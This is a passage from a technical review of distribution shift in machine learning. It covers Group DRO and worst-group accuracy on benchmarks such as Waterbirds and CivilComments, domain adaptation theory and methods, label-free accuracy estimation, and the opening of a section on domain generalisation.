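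The remedy was regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%. Stopping training early also worked. Small groups have larger gaps between training and test performance, so a further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that researchers tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

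The next table gives worst-group accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
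| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. Reweighting came close to group DRO on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where the model learned the rare group at the expense of the others.

### CivilComments

CivilComments is the only pure subpopulation shift dataset in WILDS, the benchmark of Koh and colleagues. It contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic. Crowdworkers marked which comments are toxic and which mention any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Each identity gives two groups, its toxic comments and its non-toxic comments, and the score is the lowest accuracy among these 16 groups. The split by toxicity matters because a model could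 have the same overall accuracy for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

In 2021, Koh and colleagues reported only one dataset in their benchmark on which any of the robust methods they tried clearly beat ordinary training. On that dataset, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.9%.

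Knowing the identities contributed little to the gain. When Koh and colleagues simply sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, the worst group reached 69.2%, which differs from 70.0% by much less than the variation between training runs. Their Group DRO also used only four groups, which combined toxicity with whether a comment mentions Black people, because the method needs groups that don't overlap and a comment can mention several identities.

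Later scores are only slightly higher. *UNMASK* (2026) reports about 72% on the same 16 groups with last-layer retraining, which takes an ordinarily trained network and refits only its final layer on a small dataset, usually balanced across groups. The method was the best of those compared on CivilComments but no better than ordinary training on a sentence-comparison task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining, though by less than expected given its prominence.

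CivilComments scores are often not comparable across papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes an experiment with four coarse groups, which is a different test from the one with 16 groups. Baselines also differ in strength. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% for ordinary training in an earlier benchmark and 69.4% for its own stronger version. That difference is as large as many of the gains papers report for new methods.

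### Which kinds of subgroup shift the methods help with

That earlier benchmark is *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated the training three times.

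They describe each input $x$ by its core features, which really indicate the outcome $y$, and an attribute $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the prediction into three factors:

$$P(y|x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}|y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a|y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a|x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The three factors are the evidence from the core features (which Yang and colleagues assume is stable), the influence of the attribute, and how common the outcome is. Skewed training data can distort the last two, which gives four basic types of shift.

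To find out which part of a network causes the problem, they rebalanced the training data separately for the final layer and for the earlier layers, which turn the input into features. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

| Type of shift | Problem in the training data | Rebalanced final layer | Rebalanced feature layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the outcome, but not in the test data | +8.1 | −0.3 |
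| Class imbalance | Some outcomes are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The full set of algorithms followed the same pattern, with consistent gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little gain under attribute imbalance and none under attribute generalisation. This report classes attribute generalisation as domain generalisation.

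Two chest X-ray datasets illustrate the difference. On CheXpert, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% with ordinary training to 74.7% with Group DRO. On MIMIC-CXR, where the imbalance is mainly between patient groups, ordinary training reached 68.6% and the best other method 68.7%. Even the gain on CheXpert may be due more to a weak baseline than to Group DRO, since *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* reached 75.6% with stronger ordinary training.

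Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so a diagnostic model could find more of the sick patients in every group but raise more false alarms.

### Missing group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and most other methods need group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues found that group labels in the training data greatly helped methods designed to use them. In their tests without these labels, the methods treated each outcome class as a group.

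Missing labels in the validation data did less harm, provided that researchers chose models by worst-class accuracy (for example, the lower of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients). Yang and colleagues used six datasets to compare several rules for deciding when to stop training. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, compared with an ideal choice made by looking at the test results. Choosing by average accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points on average, and by 30.9 on CheXpert. Worst-class accuracy can still miss a model's failure on a small group in both classes, because the large groups may hide it.

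Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that Group DRO does not directly control the error on groups missing from its list. They prove that every set of groups contains at least one for which, if it is omitted, either ordinary training already solves the incomplete worst-group problem or some solution to that problem has a higher error on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm.

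Their own method needs no group labels. It looks for patterns among the cases where an ordinary model gave the correct answer a low probability, then learns a small correction for them. On intensive-care records, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.1 points from 72.1%. On an international registry of heart patients, it rose by 0.9 points from 93.3%, where there was little room for improvement.

Even with a complete set of labels, researchers still have to choose how to group the data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested Group DRO and resampling with different groupings on four datasets, including chest X-rays and CivilComments. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

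### When a group gap is not caused by shift

A model can do worse on one group simply because that group is harder to predict. Training a second model only on that group, with as many examples as the first model had, is one way to check. If the gap closes, the group's small share of the original data probably caused it. If the gap remains, changing the proportions is unlikely to help.

Koh and colleagues ran this test on New York police records of stop-and-frisk stops from 2009 to 2012. They oppose the policy as discriminatory and used the data as a realistic example of group differences. The task was to predict, from what an officer could observe beforehand, whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision for each group.

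| Training data (equal numbers of stops) | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

Training only on Black pedestrians did not improve the model's performance on them. Training only on the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, gave a precision of 7.4% there instead of 7.5%. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, so the model did worst on the majority.

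Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and that better predictions might need more information about each stop. Using precision as the measure probably also contributes to the gap, because precision falls when fewer people have weapons, even if the model separates those with and without weapons equally well. Black people stopped by the police were one-fifth as likely to have a weapon as white people who were stopped. Koh and colleagues didn't try Group DRO on these data because the test suggested that it wouldn't help.

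The test needs enough data from the group, which often isn't available. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the CivilComments training data, too few to train a good model on their own. Some of the gap between 92.2% and 56.0% may therefore come from comments that are hard to judge, rather than from the group proportions.

### Scientific uses, and tiny or noisy groups

Subpopulation shift suits a hospital that predicts outcomes for its own patients when some combinations of age, sex or ethnicity are rare in its records. It also suits skin cancer diagnosis, because benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones. It no longer fits if the groups themselves change. Gourabathina and colleagues note that the relevant patient groups in the COVID-19 pandemic changed with new variants, vaccination and treatments, so a list of groups from early in the pandemic would have become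 outdated.

Worst-group error is the right measure if the future mix of groups is unknown, or if a failure in any one group would be unacceptable. If researchers know the mix and only the total number of errors matters, the average error under that mix is better.

When test groups are small, the lowest measured group accuracy tends to be below the true accuracy of any group. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 16 groups, and the test set contains 50 cases from each. The lowest measured accuracy will then be about 70% on average, purely by chance. With 1,000 cases per group, it would be about 78%.

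Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found this problem in real comparisons. They tried to improve a language model's worst-group accuracy by rewording its instructions instead of retraining it. On CivilComments, the best of 36 versions gained 1.9 points, but if all 36 had been equally good, the best would have gained 2.7 points on average by luck. When they repeatedly resampled the test data, the original worst group was still the worst in less than half of the resamples.

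The number of groups also matters. On MultiNLI, 17 of 22 reworded instructions gave a statistically significant gain on the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples into ten random groups, none of the instructions gave a significant gain in the worst group, although the average effect size did not change.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate progress. In a test on six languages, one set of instructions raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language after a small drop that was within chance variation, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain on the initially worst group alongside the worst-group gain.

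Averaging over several of the worst groups is a possible compromise. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) created image datasets with up to 400 groups each. They found that when there were many groups, tuning models on a set of the worst groups gave better final worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single worst one. However, in Marchenko and Somov's data, the average over the worst quarter of groups was more stable than the minimum mainly because it ranked the instructions almost as the ordinary average did. More test cases from the rare groups would be better, where researchers can get them.

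**Noisy groups.** Suppose 30% of the recorded outcomes in group B are wrong at random. Even a perfect model would have a measured error of 30% on B. Among models with that error on B, the worst-group objective gives the same score to one that errs on 5% of A and one that errs on 25%, so it does not favour the model that is more accurate on A.

Piratla showed that noise can also distort Group DRO's training. In a simulation with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, he flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO trained almost entirely on the noisy group, because its loss stayed the highest. Piratla's alternative favours the group whose training step most reduces the average loss across all groups. It gave a lower worst-group error and models that varied less from run to run.

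Another option is to compare each group's error with the lowest error that seems achievable for that group. Koh and colleagues suggest such an adjustment for CivilComments, where people may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others. Estimating this error also requires a lot of data from each group, so the adjustment is least reliable for the smallest groups.

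## Domain adaptation: target inputs without target labels

Group DRO and similar methods need labelled examples from every target group. Domain adaptation instead uses unlabelled inputs from the target, which in many sciences are much cheaper to collect than labels. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) give several examples in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. Satellites photograph every country, but measuring household wealth takes a field survey. Public chemical databases list the structures of millions of molecules, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether a molecule has a given biological effect. Hospitals accumulate slides during normal work, but a pathologist has to outline the tumours by hand.

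The inputs reveal the target's $P(X)$, including which kinds of cases are common, whether image colours differ from the source, and whether some cases are unlike any seen there. They do not reveal $P(Y|X)$, so they did not help in the earlier construction with two possible worlds. Every adaptation method therefore adds an assumption about how the source and target are related.

### Importance weighting

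Importance weighting assumes that $P(Y|X)$ is the same in source and target, and that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Write $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the two distributions. The target error is then

$$R_T(f) = \sum_{x,y} P_T(x)\,P_T(y|x)\,L(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P_S(x)\,P_S(y|x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,L(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(X)\,L(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The middle step replaces $P_T(y|x)$ with $P_S(y|x)$, which the assumption allows, and multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$. The weight $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ is how many times as common an input is in the target as in the source. The last expression uses only source labels.

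Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs from two habitats.

| Habitat | Share of source | Share of target | Model's error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 80% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |
| Grassland | 20% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |

The source error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the target error is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31. Weighting the source errors gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.4 = 0.31, which equals the target error. An ecologist could calculate the weighted error without identifying any animals in the target photographs, because the weights depend only on how many photographs come from each habitat.

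Training can use the same weights, so that the model minimises an estimate of its target error. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. By a standard rule of thumb, the effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the average squared weight (when the weights average one). Here that average is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² ≈ 2.56, so 1,000 labelled photographs have an effective number of about 390.

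Now suppose the target photographs are 30% forest, 60% grassland and 10% wetland, and the source has no wetland. The weight for wetland would be 0.10/0, which is undefined. Forest and grassland contribute 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.27 to the target error, and wetland contributes anything from 0 to 0.10. The true error lies between 0.27 and 0.37, and more source data cannot narrow that range. The target inputs are still useful because they show that a tenth of the target has no counterpart in the source.

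For images or molecules, the weights can't be estimated by counting how often each exact input occurs. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 90% probability of coming from the target, that input's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 classical adaptation methods on simulated data and on eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. Reweighting made little difference on most of the real data. They suggest that source and target often did not contain the same kinds of input, in which case tuning tends to select nearly equal weights. In simulated covariate shift, the problem reweighting is designed for, it helped linear models but made little difference to flexible ones. A flexible model can fit forest and grassland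 separately, so extra weight on grassland changes little. A linear model has to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other, so the weights matter more.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical result on domain adaptation does not require $P(Y|X)$ to stay fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered yes-or-no predictions by any model $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, their bound is

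$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

**Source error.** The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the model's error on the source, which researchers can measure with their labelled data.

**Divergence.** Two models from the family may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The term $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. Estimating it requires no labels.

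**Error of the best joint model.** The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. If the correct labels for the same inputs differ between source and target, $\lambda$ is large, and low source error is little assurance of low target error.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint model $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most the divergence term. Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

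Suppose a detector errs on 5% of source cases, the divergence term is 10%, and the best joint model errs on 2% of cases in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 4%. The target error is then at most 19%. In the two-worlds construction, $\lambda$ is zero because one rule makes no errors in either domain. But the source and target inputs do not overlap, so for a flexible family of models the divergence term is so large that the bound is useless.

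Ben-David and colleagues approximated the divergence by training a linear classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is $e$ on equal numbers of both, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly. On Amazon reviews, a larger estimate went with a larger loss of accuracy when they trained on one kind of product and tested on another. The numerical value of the bound was of little use, however, because for a model trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing, the estimate alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

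Calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues ignored it for product reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same across products. A scientist who uses unlabelled target data needs a similar argument, based on subject knowledge, for ignoring $\lambda$.

### When matching features does harm

The bound suggests transforming the inputs into features whose distribution is the same in source and target, while keeping the source error low. CORAL penalises differences between the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the features between the two domains. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) adds a second network trained to predict the domain from the features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. For stained tissue, the hope is that the features retain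 the shape of the cells but not the colour of the stain.

Matching feature distributions forces errors when an outcome is more common in one domain than in the other. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. If the features have identical distributions at both hospital systems, any classifier that uses them flags the same share $p$ of X-rays at each. Its error is at least $|34.2\% - p|$ at Mount Sinai and at least $|p - 1.0\%|$ in Indiana, so the two errors add up to at least 33.2%. A classifier that was perfect at Mount Sinai would misclassify at least 33.2% of the Indiana X-rays.

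In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove a general result of this kind, which also covers imperfect matching:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ the features, and the result holds when the outcome distributions differ between domains at least as much as the feature distributions do. If outcome rates differ, matching the features more closely raises the lower bound on the combined error. For the two pneumonia rates and perfect matching, this bound is only about 8%, much lower than the direct argument gives. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest.

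They also trained DANN to transfer between three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, whose digit proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods that only match features and minimise source error as fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ.

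Matching the input distributions can also fail when both domains have the same label proportions. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. Half of each domain has label 1, and the rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the distributions match exactly, but label 1 then covers the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. At every point, a model that uses the shifted inputs is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. Matching reduced the divergence term of the Ben-David bound to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this failure, because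 the shifted inputs have the same distribution in both domains.

If $P(Y|X)$ already differs between domains, matching does not correct the difference. In the schizophrenia trials described earlier, making the records of two trials look alike would not remove any effect of the trials' different contexts.

Matching can also remove useful information. In the habitat example, the source and target have different proportions of forest and grassland, so a network can match its features only by discarding information about habitat, which may help to identify the animal. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples with partly overlapping domains in which ordinary training on the source alone does better than matching.

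The results of Lalou and colleagues show how much the type of shift matters. The table gives accuracy for one method of each kind. Optimal transport moves the source points onto the target points with the least total movement, and its linear version applies a single shift and stretch to all the source data.

| Data | No adaptation | Reweighting (KLIEP) | Optimal transport (EntOT) | Linear transport (LinOT) | Trained on target labels |
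|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated covariate shift | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Simulated label shift | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Simulated conditional shift | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Product reviews | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Optimal transport did as well as training on target labels in simulated conditional shift, but lost 25 points when only the label proportions changed. Lalou and colleagues also attribute its loss on the product reviews to a change in label proportions. When the type of shift is unknown, as it usually is in practice, they recommend simple linear methods because these gave modest gains on the real data with little risk of harm.

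### What unlabelled data added in practice

In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets in the WILDS benchmark. They kept the labelled data and the evaluation metrics unchanged, so any gain over ordinary training had to come from the unlabelled data or from the method that used it.

Besides CORAL and DANN, they tried self-training, in which a model labels the new inputs and then trains on those labels. In Noisy Student, one version of this, a trained model labels the inputs and a second model trains on altered copies of the images with those labels. They also tried self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data by solving an artificial task, such as filling in missing words, and then trains on the labelled source data. The table shows scores on the out-of-distribution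 test sets (higher is better).

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | Self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use, worst-region accuracy | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals at new cameras, F1 score | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
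| Wheat heads in new fields, accuracy | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of new molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 66.6 | – | – | – | 65.7 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – | 53.9 |

Clear gains appeared only in the first two rows. CORAL and DANN never beat ordinary training. The molecular result should caution chemists, because unlabelled structures are easy to obtain but none of the methods used them to improve predictions. The successful methods relied on altering images in ways that do not change the label, such as varying the colours, and comparable techniques for text and molecules were less developed.

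Much of the improvement on tumours did not need target data. Ordinary training on unaltered images scored 70.8%, and random alterations to the labelled images, including changes of colour, raised this to 82.0%. The unlabelled wildlife photographs came from cameras other than the test cameras, so wildlife was a weaker test of adaptation.

Two of the datasets had labels for the "unlabelled" images. Ordinary training with these labels reached 58.7% on land use, up from 34.8%, and 44.0 on wildlife, up from 32.2. The images were clearly informative once labelled, but this does not show how much of the gain a method could achieve without labels.

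More recent work suggests that choosing a model is a large part of the problem. Adaptation methods have many settings, and without target labels researchers cannot check which settings work. Sagawa and colleagues chose settings with the help of labelled data from a separate validation domain, which a hospital may not have. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods on eleven transfers between medical datasets, including brain scans, chest X-rays and images of the retina. The best adapted model for each transfer averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for models trained on labelled target data. They also tried 13 rules for picking a model without target labels. Even with the rule that turned out best for each transfer, the picked models fell on average 6.4 points short of the best available model.

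This gap could be too large because the best model was chosen on the same target data used to report its accuracy. In one transfer between brain-scan collections, each test fold contained only about 78 people, so the top score among more than a thousand model snapshots is partly luck. The gap could also be too small, because nobody would know in advance which rule to use, and no rule did well on every transfer.

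In that brain-scan transfer, the choice of selection rule also changed whether adaptation appeared to help. The best rule selected adapted models with 85.7% accuracy and unadapted models with 80.9%. A rule that favours confident and varied predictions selected adapted models with 83.2% accuracy and unadapted models with 84.2%. Differences of this size are within the variation between folds.

Voting among selection rules helps in choosing a model. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) had each rule nominate a model from each adaptation method, averaged the nominated models' predictions, and picked the model that agreed most with this average. On seven transfers, the picked model averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best individual rule and 90.8% for the best available model.

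Results for one pair of datasets also need not hold when the source and target are swapped. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) examines all twenty ordered pairs of five chest X-ray collections and relates the success of adaptation to how well a fixed network separates sick from healthy patients in each collection beforehand. The analysis is exploratory because it covers only five collections, but if the relationship holds, researchers would not need to train a separate model for every pair.

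### A few labels, several sources, or no time to retrain

When a few target labels exist, a model can be trained to minimise a weighted average of its errors on target and source data, with weight $\alpha$ on the target error. Ben-David and colleagues derived the best $\alpha$ from the sizes of the two samples, the complexity of the model and the distance between the domains. In their example, the model has about 1,600 parameters and the domains are fairly far apart. With 1,000 target examples and 10,000 source examples, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.27, so each target example counts almost four times as much as a source example.

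With more than about 3,130 target examples in that case, the best $\alpha$ is 1. Even unlimited source data then does more harm than good, because it pulls the model towards answers that suit the source. The threshold comes from a loose bound, so it isn't precise, but it is a reason to compare against a model trained only on target data.

A few target labels can also help to choose between trained models. In the medical study with eleven transfers, using a small number of target labels narrowed the gap between the chosen model and the best one available, but did not close it.

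With several source domains, researchers can also choose how much weight each one gets. Suppose one region supplied only forest photographs and another only grassland. Weighting them 30% and 70% gives a mix that resembles a target with 30% forest and 70% grassland, which neither region does alone. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the distance between the target and the weighted mix of sources. Weighting sources differently from their shares of the data reduces precision somewhat. If the two regions supplied equal numbers of photographs, weights of 30% and 70% reduce the effective sample size to about 86% of the actual number.

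Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to cases with few target inputs or with shortcuts in the source data. They estimate $P(Y|X)$ separately in each source, assume that the target's $P(Y|X)$ is some mixture of these, and allow the target inputs to differ slightly from the few observed. They then train the model against the worst case within these limits, much as Group DRO trains against the worst group. They report large gains over other methods on digits, Waterbirds and CelebA, especially when target inputs were very scarce. The approach offers no protection if the target's $P(Y|X)$ is unlike that of any source.

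**Test-time adaptation** is used when the target inputs arrive only after the model is in use. It updates the model with each batch of new inputs, before or while making predictions for them. A common version recalculates the averages that the network uses to standardise its features, so that features from a new scanner's brighter images end up on the usual scale. Another version changes a few parameters to make the predictions more confident.

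Both versions depend on what is in the batch. If nearly all the slides in a hospital's batch contain tumours, recalculating the averages may remove part of the signal that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue. Making predictions more confident also reinforces any mistakes the model already makes. Because the model changes during use, the accuracy researchers measured before release no longer describes the model making the predictions.

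Source-free adaptation is a variant that adapts a trained model using target inputs, without the original training data. This suits hospitals that may share a model but not patient records. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 12.4% higher average accuracy than the best competing method on photographs from wildlife cameras. Researchers had picked the competing models using the target labels, an advantage that no real user would have.

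### Estimating accuracy without labels

Target inputs can also help to decide whether to use a model at all, because they can be used to estimate its accuracy on the target. Importance weighting gives one estimate, as in the habitat example, but other methods don't need weights. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a labelled validation set to choose a confidence threshold. If a model is 90% accurate on that set, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of the validation cases exceed. If 70% of the target inputs exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method, Agreement, uses how often pairs of models give the same answer on the target, because models that agree more often tend to be more accurate.

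In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranks the models perfectly, 0 means its ranking is no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to prefer the worse models.

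| Dataset | Type of change | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| NICO++ | Image background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
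| CelebA | Worst group only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 |

The averages somewhat understate how well the methods did on the easier datasets, because one of the ten ranked models there in almost exactly the reverse order. Without it, the average on CIFAR-10-C would be 0.92. With or without it, the methods worked well for artificial corruption, which most earlier studies had used to test them, and much less reliably for natural changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ was easy because its shift mostly affects $P(X)$ and leaves $P(Y|X)$ fairly stable.

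Three subpopulation datasets gave the worst results. Yu and colleagues think overconfidence is the likely reason. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women is confidently wrong about blond men, so its confidence does not reveal these errors. To test the role of such shortcuts, they predicted accuracy separately for each object category in another dataset, where the categories have no misleading clue. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so small or unusual groups are not a problem in themselves.

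One method had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds. It gives a model a lower score the further its predictions depart from the proportions of outcomes in the validation data. The Waterbirds target group contains only water birds, while most of the validation birds are land birds. A perfect model would predict "water bird" every time and receive a very low score, which probably explains the reversed ranking. The method implicitly assumes that outcome proportions stay the same, an assumption that also undermines feature matching.

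Even a correlation near 1 only helps researchers choose between models, and does not show that the best one is accurate enough to use. If they can label 100 randomly chosen target cases, they can measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 8 points, whatever the kind of shift.

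## Domain generalisation: no data from the target

A hospital considering a tumour detector can label a hundred of its own slides and measure the detector's accuracy on them. If no pathologist is available to label slides, the hospital can still supply unlabelled ones for adaptation. Someone who releases a detector for any hospital to download has neither kind of data from the hospitals that will use it. They have labelled slides from several source hospitals and need a reason to expect the detector to work elsewhere.

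Differences between the source domains, such as stain colours that vary while tumours keep their shape, are the only substitute for target data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers often destroy this information by shuffling their data. For example, the digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, came from different writers under different conditions. Its creators mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, which hid the features that are stable across writers.

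Researchers can't learn from the source domains alone how a new domain will differ, so they also need an assumption. They may assume that the target comes from the same population of domains as the sources, that some relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every domain, or that the target differs from the sources only in ways they can describe.

### A common population of domains

Flow cytometry measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the relevant cells from the rest, usually by drawing lines on scatter plots. The measurements vary from patient to patient, but each cell type tends to be high or low on the same properties in nearly everyone.

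Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, use this example for a formal setting that goes back to a 2011 conference paper. Each patient is a domain with a distribution $P$, and these distributions are themselves independent draws from a distribution over distributions, $\mu$. The aim is a low average loss on a new draw:

$$R^{\mu}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(f(X),Y)]$$

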